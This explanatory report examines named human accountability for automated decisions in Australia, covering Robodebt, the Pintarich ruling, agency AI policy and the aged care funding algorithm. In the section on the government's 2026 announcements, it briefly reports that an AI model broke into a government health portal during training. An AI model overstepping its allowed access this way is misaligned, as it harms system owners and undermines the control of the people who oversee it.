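# Named human accountability for AI decisions: what regulators require in Australia and comparable jurisdictions

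## Named accountability and the capacity to oversee

Named accountability is a rule or practice under which an identified person, and not only their employer, answers for an AI system or its decisions. The idea has spread because software now does work that once belonged to a loan officer or a benefits clerk. Officials and lawyers use the term automated decision-making (ADM) when a computer system makes all or a large part of a decision, with or without AI. A customer refused by a clerk could in principle find the clerk and ask why. Now the process may involve a software supplier, a data team, a risk committee and a score, without any person having decided that customer's case.

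Regulators in Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Singapore and the United States ask organisations to assign people to oversee AI decisions. Some want a senior person to answer for the whole system, while others want someone, often quite junior, to review individual cases. Organisations can easily name someone, but it is much harder to show that this person could have understood, questioned and changed the decision. Rules with similar naming requirements differ considerably in how much proof of this they demand.

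### Three questions about one loan

Suppose a bank uses a tool to screen personal loan applications, and the tool refuses 1,000 of them a week. One employee, the case reviewer, approves the refusals before the letters go out. One executive is listed in the bank's register of AI systems as the system owner, who answers for the tool as a whole. This kind of arrangement is not unusual.

If a refusal turns out to be wrong, at least three questions arise, and people often treat them as one.

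The bank is ordinarily legally liable, since it holds the licence and deals with the customer. It can be liable even for a refusal that no employee saw. Some statutes also put duties on individual executives, and the bank may have a claim against the firm that sold it the tool. A court or regulator decides these questions afterwards.

The system owner is the executive who answers for the choice to buy the tool, the score below which it refuses an application, the kinds of customer it handles badly and whether the bank should keep using it. This executive will probably never open an application.

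If a nurse's income varies with her shifts and the tool marks her as unstable, the case reviewer is the only person at the bank who might notice that she is a good risk. But the reviewer sees files one at a time. If the tool wrongly marks down every shift worker, the reviewer sees what look like unrelated hard cases, and it takes someone with the system owner's view across cases to recognise the pattern.

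A policy that promises "human accountability" could be an answer to any of the three. The vagueness is convenient for the bank, which can point to the reviewer when asked about the tool and to the executive when asked about the nurse.

The reviewer in this example works a full-time week of 38 hours, which allows about two minutes and 17 seconds for each refusal, even without breaks or other duties. The screen shows a name, a score and the word "decline". The reviewer can approve the refusal by clicking a button, but to reverse it must send the file to the credit risk team, whose policy is never to lend below the cut-off score. The executive receives a quarterly report on how many applications the tool processed and how fast, with nothing on wrongful refusals. Only the supplier can change the cut-off, and only a committee that the executive does not sit on can suspend the tool.

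If a regulator asked for names, this bank could provide both within the hour, but the nurse would still not get the loan. This is nominal accountability, in which a named person lacks the authority, knowledge, information or time to affect the decisions they answer for. It can happen without anyone at the bank acting in bad faith. One person saved money on reviewers, another signed the supplier's standard contract, and a third filled in the register.

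### What a person needs in order to oversee

An accountability arrangement is more than nominal when the named people have oversight capacity, meaning the authority, competence, information, time and technical means to detect and correct a system's errors.

The case reviewer has authority if they can replace the tool's output with a different decision that stands. The executive has authority if they can change the cut-off or stop using the tool. To be competent, the reviewer needs to know enough about lending and how the tool usually behaves to recognise a bad refusal. The executive needs to know what the tool predicts, where it tends to fail and which questions the supplier avoids answering. Neither needs to be able to build the model.

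The information people need also depends on their role. The reviewer needs the reasons for the score, the documents behind those reasons, and anything the tool did not take into account, such as a letter from the nurse's employer. The executive needs error rates, complaints and overrides, broken down by type of customer. Mistaken refusals are harder to detect than bad loans, because a bad loan shows up in the bank's losses, while refusing someone who would have repaid leaves no trace in its ordinary figures. The bank therefore has to look for these mistakes, for example by having experienced lenders reassess a random sample of refused files from scratch.

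The time a reviewer has for each case is mostly the available hours divided by the number of cases, as above, but it also matters whether the reviewer sees the file before the refusal takes effect. A reviewer who sees it after the refusal letter has gone out is handling a complaint, because it is too late to stop the refusal.

Authority is easy to confuse with the technical means to exercise it. The executive may have the authority to suspend the tool but no practical way to use it. If the bank has let go of the staff who used to assess loans by hand, suspending the tool means closing the loan business.

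For each of these, an organisation can produce some evidence from documents it has on file, but other evidence exists only if somebody has done the work.

| Part of oversight capacity | Shows that the arrangement exists on paper | Shows that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Job description or written delegation | Refusals that the reviewer reversed and that stayed reversed; a change to the tool on the executive's instruction |
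| Competence | Certificate from a training course | Results on test files with known errors; minutes of the executive's questions and what came of them |
| Information | Supplier's manual | A copy of the screen as the reviewer saw it; the error reports that reached the executive |
| Time | Staffing plan | Time stamps for each file, set against the weekly volume |
| Technical means | Written shutdown procedure | A dated drill in which staff switched the tool off and assessed loans by hand |

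Even the better evidence, such as how often a reviewer overrides the tool, can be ambiguous. If a reviewer reversed two of 1,000 refusals last week, the tool may nearly always be right, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The bank could find out by slipping 50 refusals it already knows are wrong into the queue. If the reviewer catches 45, the low override rate suggests that the tool is accurate, but if the reviewer catches only four, the review is not an effective check. Even a diligent reviewer may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

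Having plenty of one part of the capacity to oversee does not make up for lacking another. Five more reviewers would allow over 13 minutes per file, but if they had no power to reverse a refusal, the same refusal letters would still go out.

One argument for naming people before any of this is in place is that they will then push for the capacity to oversee. An executive who knows they will be blamed has a strong personal reason to demand the error reports, and may refuse to take on the tool without a way to switch it off. This seems plausible for executives, provided that they can refuse the role and believe a regulator would actually pursue them. It is much less plausible for the case reviewer, who has little bargaining power and did not choose the workload.

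### Who regulates AI decisions in Australia

Four federal bodies come up repeatedly in the Australian rules. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds to keep them financially sound. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies, financial markets and financial services, including how lenders treat their customers. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Privacy Act 1988, which governs how organisations handle personal information. The Attorney-General's Department advises the government on law and develops policy on privacy and on automated decisions by federal agencies, but it does not regulate companies.

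The loan tool could interest the first three regulators at once: APRA as a risk to manage, ASIC as conduct towards customers, and the OAIC as a use of personal data. Australia has no general AI statute for them to apply. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the country has relied mainly on technology-neutral laws, which apply whatever tool a company uses, and on voluntary guidance going back to a set of AI Ethics Principles in 2019.

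The National AI Plan of December 2025 continued that approach. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats established laws as the foundation for managing AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and advise ministers and regulators. The chapter makes "every organisation developing and using AI" responsible for identifying and responding to harms, but contains no duty to name an individual. The department acknowledged that businesses are often unsure about their liability when they adopt AI, and promised to clarify how existing law applies.

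In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, Henry Fraser (2026), a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, recounts how the government dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. The guardrails would have imposed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on suppliers of AI and on those who use it in high-impact settings, which might well have included banks screening loan applicants. Fraser points out that the consultation had found existing laws inadequate, a finding the plan does not address. A Treasury review in October 2025 was more reassuring, but it looked only at consumer law, so it gives little support to the plan's wider premise.

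### What the government announced in July 2026

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate their design. The speech changed little about who answers for a decision, although Baker McKenzie called it a significant shift. The accompanying press release, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, is largely about data centres, which must underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. It also includes a promise to give artists control over the use of their work to train AI. The government expected to legislate the standards in early 2027, and Albanese said he did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk".

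Five days later a group of ministers published a list of safety priorities that comes closer to the subject. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* has five items, each with a minister in charge:

- a Digital Duty of Care, requiring AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance (Minister for Communications);
- a second round of privacy reform (Attorney-General);
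- AI safety in the workplace, through a forum of government, employers and unions (Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations);
- options in consumer law for problems such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about customers to set what they pay, and purchases by AI agents (Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury);
- a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies (Attorney-General).

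Fraser was unimpressed. Most of the items were old policies that had sat idle for months or years. Each had a minister, but it was unclear who would make them fit together. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* partly answers this by giving that office the job of coordinating ministers' work, but coordination is weaker than the power to overrule a minister whose part of the work has stalled.

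Some items on the list have since progressed. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Act requires online platforms to assess their risks in writing every year and exposes them to very large fines. The duty also covers providers of AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The Act targets seriously harmful material and conduct online, which is far removed from a decision to refuse a loan. On privacy, the Attorney-General released a draft bill on 31 August. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) lists among the measures a "fair and reasonable" test for collecting and using personal information, which could matter a good deal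 to lenders.

A separate plan came out of a security incident. In June an OpenAI model had broken into a government health statistics portal during training. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) recounts. On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator, compulsory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models, the most capable systems. The regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, but the duties described by 

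The frontier model security obligations described in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* fall on the companies that develop such models. A bank that buys a credit tool would not come under them. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that later that month a parliamentary committee on AI backed the new regulator among more than 40 recommendations, none of which is yet law.

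Of the five July priorities, the framework for federal agencies bears most directly on who is accountable for automated decisions. It would not help the nurse, whose lender is a private company. The royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, recommended reform of this kind in July 2023. Three years later, ministers were still promising to develop it.

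## Robodebt and the law on who makes a computer's decision

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover what it believed were overpaid welfare benefits. The software used no AI and did little more than divide and subtract. A general manager, a departmental secretary and ministers were in charge of the scheme, but for more than four years it demanded money that people did not owe.

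### How averaging produced a false debt

The amount of welfare a person can claim in Australia depends on what they earned that fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid them over a whole tax year. The department's software compared that total with the income the person had reported while on benefits, and sent a letter if the two did not match. If the person did not reply, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software spread the total evenly across the fortnights. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department raised a debt.

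Take a cook who works for half the tax year and earns $26,000, or $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Then the restaurant closes. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and collects a benefit of $500 each time. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. (The real rates were more complicated.)

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
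|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Cut in benefit for that income | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Correct benefit for the fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |
| Debt with the scheme's 10% penalty | $0 | $6,435 |

The cook owes nothing, although her employer's figure is correct. If she logs on and confirms it, she triggers the calculation in the right-hand column. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that people confirmed their employers' figures without any warning that this would happen. The debt notices did not explain the calculation either.

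Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but sparingly. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length, compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if that didn't resolve the matter, require the employer to produce pay records. These officers were in effect case reviewers, and the expected savings depended on doing without them. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance division's phone number off them to make people respond online.

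The work of checking passed to recipients, who had to prove their earnings from up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most cases would end in averaging. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online scheme.

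Most of the reviews came after the department had good reason to stop. In December 2016 and January 2017, the press reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Only about 220,000 of the roughly 1.15 million reviews listed in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission date from before 2017.

Sources differ on how many people were affected. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, spoke of 433,000 victims. The Prime Minister of Australia's press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims.

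Taxpayers are covering the cost of robodebt through the Commonwealth. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved $475 million in compensation in June 2026, on top of about $112 million distributed in 2022 and the debts already refunded or cancelled. Some victims will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money. A Reuters report in Chronicle.lu (2025) put the total cost of repayments and compensation at $2.4 billion.

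### What the officials knew

Human Services built and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Late in 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing and agreed that the departments should develop the plan. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it three weeks later.

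The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed in the meantime. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services obtained a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, which cited no statute or case to support it. Senior officials then explained away the 2014 advice with an account the Royal Commission found to be untrue. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, told the government that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The scheme ended shortly afterwards.

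A later investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), also found that the branch that developed the scheme knew very little about social security law, did not properly involve its own department's lawyers and worked to an unrealistic timetable. With competent independent advice, Cabinet would very probably have rejected the scheme or approved it only with a change in the law.

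The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Morrison was not personally at fault because he had relied on the departmental secretaries who sign off proposals. It accepted that ministers bear ultimate responsibility for what goes to Cabinet in their names, but held that they do not have the time, or in most cases the ability, to recheck whether a proposal needs legislation. The Robodebt proposal was one of 51 in a single portfolio's budget submission, and ministers on the committee worked mainly from Finance Department summaries in meetings that lasted four to six hours. The commission's reasoning may well be fair to Morrison, but it would ordinarily make a minister's accountability for budget proposals close to nominal.

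### What happened to the people named

The Royal Commission used a sealed chapter of its report to refer six people to the anti-corruption body. That body at first declined to investigate them and reconsidered only after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six, both already retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services during the first years of the scheme. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because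 a criminal court could not use key statements they had made to the commission and the remaining evidence was too weak.

A separate inquiry considered whether public servants had broken their code of conduct. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* blames a fairly small number of them for "lacking courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions", among other things. Wong (2024), in *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*, reports that the inquiry found 97 breaches by 12 of the 16 people who came before it, but named only Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon.

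The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code* reports 12 breaches by Campbell, including allowing a culture that kept problems from being considered, and 13 by Leon. The inquiry found that Leon had been slow to tell her minister about the Solicitor-General's advice, though she said she stood by what she had done to end the scheme. The welfare body ACOSS pointed out that the commissioner could not sanction either of them because both had left the public service. They have to disclose the findings only if they seek government work again.

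Establishing what someone had told the Ombudsman was easier than holding anyone to account for hundreds of thousands of wrong debt demands. The anti-corruption body stressed that serious maladministration is often not corruption. It quoted the Federal Court's Justice Murphy, who wrote in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that proving they knew it was unlawful was a different matter. A rule that assigned duties to a role in advance would avoid some of this difficulty, because a regulator could ask whether the person in that role had taken adequate steps, without having to prove what they knew.

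The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under that framework, agencies would offer a clear path to review, explain in plain language how their systems work, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Neither recommendation would require an agency to name a responsible person. The Royal Commission came closer to individual accountability when it called for powers to investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against them.

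The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. By February 2026 it had implemented those on disclosing legal advice to Cabinet and on cooperating with the Ombudsman, which deal fairly directly with how Robodebt was able to go ahead. It has moved much more slowly on the framework for automation.

### Whether a computer's output is a decision

Australian law is unclear about when a government computer's output counts as a decision, which is one reason to want a framework. Under the main federal statute on judicial review, people generally can't ask a court for review unless there is a decision. The three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a case over a form letter, disagreed about what counts as one.

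Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer in Hobart named Celantano discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner, in which the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January, a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano had not read the letter. He had not meant to waive anything, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

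Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter by mistake and he still owed interest, part of which it eventually waived. Pintarich argued that the letter had already settled the matter, so the office had no power to decide it again.

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

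Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted that such cases would stay rare. Agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and he thought the law had to recognise that technology "has altered how decisions are in fact made". He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates and signs without noticing the typist's errors. He thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what the official was thinking.

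Kerr better describes the risk for people who deal with agencies. On the majority's reasoning, the tax office was not bound by its own letter because its officer had not read it, and Pintarich was left with the loan. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, so the ruling stands.

It is uncertain how far the *Pintarich* ruling extends. A person was involved in the letter in that case, and the judges did not rule on a system that works entirely alone. The majority also accepted that its general description of a decision might not fit every issue. But if courts applied the same test to an automated refusal of a benefit, an agency might argue that there was no decision for the applicant to challenge.

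### What a deeming provision does

Parliament can avoid this problem with a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's decision as a named official's. Kerr cited one in the law on registering business names. Another was already in the welfare legislation when Robodebt began. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary, the head of the department, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Secretary's control". Any such decision is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

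The statute overcomes the *Pintarich* objection by providing a decision-maker even if nobody considered the case. The department cannot easily attribute the decision to the computer instead. A person with a complaint knows whose decision to challenge, and a tribunal or court can review it.

However, section 6A is a weak way to make a person answer for the system. One secretary might test the program on files with known errors, read a monthly report on complaints and be able to switch it off, while another with an identical program never asks how it works. Under section 6A, both have equally "made" every one of their program's decisions. The word "control" might support a more demanding reading, but the section does not set out what a secretary must do to have it. At 20,000 letters a week, no secretary could have looked at more than a handful of cases.

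The provision also attributes the decision to whoever holds the office, not to a particular individual, and by 2018 that office had passed from Campbell to Leon. Investigators needed witnesses and thousands of documents to find out what each of them had done. A deeming provision cannot make an unlawful calculation lawful either, so the cook's debt would be just as false with the Secretary's name on it.

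Sacher and Santow (2025), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, propose in *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* that each of these clauses state which decisions it covers, which human is ultimately responsible and what safeguards apply. They also propose auditing existing clauses against these criteria and amending the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, which governs how to read federal statutes, so that the use of automation is not a reason to find that no decision was made.

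Naming a responsible human in each clause would still only add a name. More importantly, they demand in their submission "genuine human oversight" of decisions that could seriously affect someone, involve discretion or carry a high risk of error. Staff would need training in the technology and the underlying law, and agencies would have to design systems that let staff step in and reverse the result. These requirements are much closer to a test of oversight capacity, and they would have restored something like the work of the old compliance officers.

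### The framework that has yet to arrive

Sacher and Santow were responding to the Attorney-General's Department, which consulted on the promised framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The department received 41 submissions, held eight roundtables and ran a survey that only 20 people answered.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports that 17 of 20 respondents rated it very important that a human can fix an automated system's error, and 18 said the same about being able to ask for a review. With so few respondents, these figures show little about public opinion.

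The submissions and meetings are better evidence of what the framework might contain. The department reports support for clear ways for humans to intervene at different stages to oversee a system, review its decisions, replace incorrect ones or audit it. It does not report who should do this or what they would need to know. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* records that Peter Leonard of the Law Council of Australia had earlier argued to a Senate inquiry into AI that the people who check automated decisions should be "not just any humans in the loop", but people with the skills to judge how reliable the system is.

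In July 2026, Australian Government ministers renewed their commitment to a framework but gave no date for it and mentioned no bill. Industry minister Tim Ayres said in a radio interview that the government wanted to ensure "there's always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making" (quoted in Ikonomou, *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*). Robodebt could have met that standard on paper, because officials drafted the proposal, a secretary signed it off and ministers approved it. But the compliance officer who would once have phoned the cook was no longer part of the process.

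The title of the Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026 is not enough to show that the bill is the promised framework or that it changes the position after *Pintarich*. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, lists the bill separately from its item on automated decision-making, which concerns guidance on a privacy disclosure rule.

Even a good statute might leave some of the causes of Robodebt in place. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the welfare law scholar Terry Carney concludes that the reforms made since the scheme better protect individuals' rights, but do little about the deeper structural reasons why automated welfare systems cause harm. One of those reasons is probably the pressure for savings that made human checks look like an unnecessary cost. For now, any duty on agencies to name someone who answers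 for AI comes mainly from government policy, which ministers can change without going to Parliament.

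## Named AI officials in Australian agencies and the aged care assessment tool

The main policy of this kind is the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which requires agencies to name people who answer for their AI. It comes from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on technology. According to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025), version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The policy probably does not cover the software that sets how much home care the government will fund for an older person, even though the trained assessors who use it cannot change its results.

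### Whom an agency must name

An accountable official is in charge of carrying out the policy across the agency. Under the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountability*, this person notifies the DTA of high-risk uses of AI, answers its questions and takes part in cross-government meetings. The job is mostly coordination, and an earlier version of the rules, the DTA's *Standard for accountable officials*, expressly did not make these officials responsible for what their agencies did with AI.

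Version 2.0 fills that gap with a second role, the accountable use case owner, who is in effect the system owner. Each use of AI covered by the policy must have one. The owner registers the use, assesses its likely impact, monitors it in operation and updates the assessment when something important changes. The owner of a high-risk use must be able to identify and manage its risks, while other owners can rely on someone else's expertise.

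Agencies can dilute the accountable official and use case owner roles by splitting either one between several people, and use case owners can delegate their tasks. The DTA recommends that agencies consider sharing ownership between business and technology areas. This is sensible because the manager who knows benefits law rarely knows the software, but it also lets each owner blame the other when something fails. Accountable officials should have the "authority and influence" to drive the policy in their agency, but the standard does not require that a use case owner be able to switch the system off.

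The owner's name and email address go into an internal register, along with the purpose of the AI, the type of technology and its risk rating. Agencies send the register to the DTA every six months, but they don't have to publish it.

### Deadlines without a penalty

The duties are mandatory, but most start a year or more after the policy does. ACS (2025), the professional association for technology workers, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) both give the staggered timetable.

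| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Name an accountable official and publish a statement on the agency's use of AI | Already in force under the earlier version |
| Adopt a strategic position on AI | 15 June 2026 |
| Name an owner for each use and set up the register | December 2026 |
| Train all staff in responsible use of AI | December 2026 |
| Begin assessing the impact of new uses | December 2026 |
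| Bring existing uses under the policy | 30 April 2027 |

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *AI use case impact assessment* describes extra duties for high-risk uses. A board or senior executive must govern the use, and someone must review it at least every 12 months and report on whether it works as intended. The agency adopting the system must also tell the DTA that it has decided to go ahead. It does not need the DTA's permission, and under the standard the notice is not meant to stop adoption.

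The policy sets no penalty for failing to meet these requirements. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper on the rules for automation, independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) points out that the AI policy is not in legislation, which limits how far anyone can enforce it, and that it is unclear whether the DTA checks compliance. She also cites research suggesting that some agencies do not comply.

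### What ASIC and APRA publish about their own officials

Agencies have to publish transparency statements, which show the public part of this system. In its statement of 25 February 2026, APRA designates a panel of three accountable officers: the Executive Director for Technology and Data, the Chief Information Officer and the Chief Data Officer. It does not give their names or explain how they divide the work. The stakes are low for now because APRA uses AI only to make its internal work more efficient.

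ASIC uses AI more widely, including to detect fraud and support decisions. Until September 2026, one executive in charge of data and AI was both accountable official and chief AI officer, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, a page that logs changes to the regulator's statement. ASIC then made its Executive Director for Digital, Data and Technology the accountable official and its Executive Director for Markets the chief AI officer. An internal AI board approves individual uses, and the register lists an owner for each.

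An outsider can therefore find out which executive runs the policy at ASIC, but not who is responsible for the tool that flagged a particular company. ASIC also promises human review or oversight before it acts on any AI output. This commitment is worthwhile, but it does not establish that the reviewer has the time or information to disagree with the output.

### How the aged care tool sets a funding level

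The government's home care programme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025 and pays for services such as nursing and help around the house. Before an older person can get funding, an assessor must assess them using the Integrated Assessment Tool.

The assessor visits or phones, asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can complete simpler home support assessments, and clinical assessors can complete comprehensive ones. The form includes 11 established clinical questionnaires, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

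One algorithm then converts the answers into one of eight funding levels for ongoing support, and another assigns a priority category. Experts estimated how much support people with particular answers would need in order to develop the scoring.

Suppose a man's answers put him at level 3, but the assessor has seen burnt saucepans in his kitchen and a month of untouched medicine, and she thinks he needs level 5. She can check that she recorded his answers correctly and write down what she saw, but she cannot enter level 5.

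### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had expected to be able to override the tool's results. In May 2025, the department's guide for assessors still allowed them to accept or adjust those results, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025). But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* (2026) reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override came about a year earlier, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. At the same hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and their qualitative observations did not count.

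Emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show officials agreeing on "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, 18 days before the programme started. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool and now receives home care, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

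The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that current legislation gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, so managers cannot tell them to use their own judgement instead.

### What the reviews can and cannot detect

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests to review assessment results in the first months of the new system, up from 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606. Applicants withdrew 215 of these, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers upheld the original result in 92 cases and varied it or set it aside in 132, which is 59% of those 224 cases.

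That figure does not give the tool's error rate, because people who seek a review are more likely than others to have a bad result. The department drew on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 when it revised the algorithm. If it is now conducting assessments at a similar pace, fewer than 1% of people assessed have asked for a review. That low rate is not very reassuring, because many applicants are frail and a review can take up to 90 days.

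According to Chaney, reviewers cannot remake the decision themselves and can only reassess the person and put the new answers through the same tool. This kind of review can catch an answer the assessor recorded wrongly, but it will repeat any error in how the algorithm weights the answers.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has attributed incorrect results to what assessors enter. Wrong answers entered by assessors surely cause some of the errors, but a review that detects only those answers cannot show that the algorithm is sound. It also leaves assessors to take the blame for results they had no power to correct.

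At least one failure came from the tool, which repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, although the disease can worsen very quickly. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a separate priority pathway for them.

The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October. Its main finding was that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit them. The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether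 outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

The extent of the department's testing is disputed. A Senate hearing was told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, as well as the 200,000 assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing whether assessors can use the questions also doesn't show whether the final formula gives people the right amount of care. The Ombudsman did not test this or measure how often the results were wrong, so there is still no reliable public estimate of the error rate.

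### The case for consistency

The government has a serious argument for a fixed formula. Aged care funding is limited, and the department sees standardisation as a way to share it consistently and fairly. If assessors could set the level themselves, two people with the same needs might get different amounts depending on who assessed them. Open Forum's article criticises the tool but accepts that experts can disagree even when they use well-developed questionnaires.

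The way the government organises assessments makes this more likely. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* records that the department awarded outside organisations $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to do the work. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days. If assessors mostly used an override to raise funding, as seems likely, the same budget would cover fewer people. Families who knew how to argue their case might also do better than others.

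HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) quotes aged care minister Sam Rae telling Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it. Assessors do supply the facts the algorithm uses, but they have no say in the result it produces from them.

A formula treats people alike if they give the same answers, even if their needs differ. It can also be consistently wrong. Open Forum's article warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and notes that no studies have compared its results with the services people go on to need. The article also argues that the error rates of the 11 questionnaires compound when the tool combines them, but this argument is weaker because errors in separate questionnaires can also cancel out.

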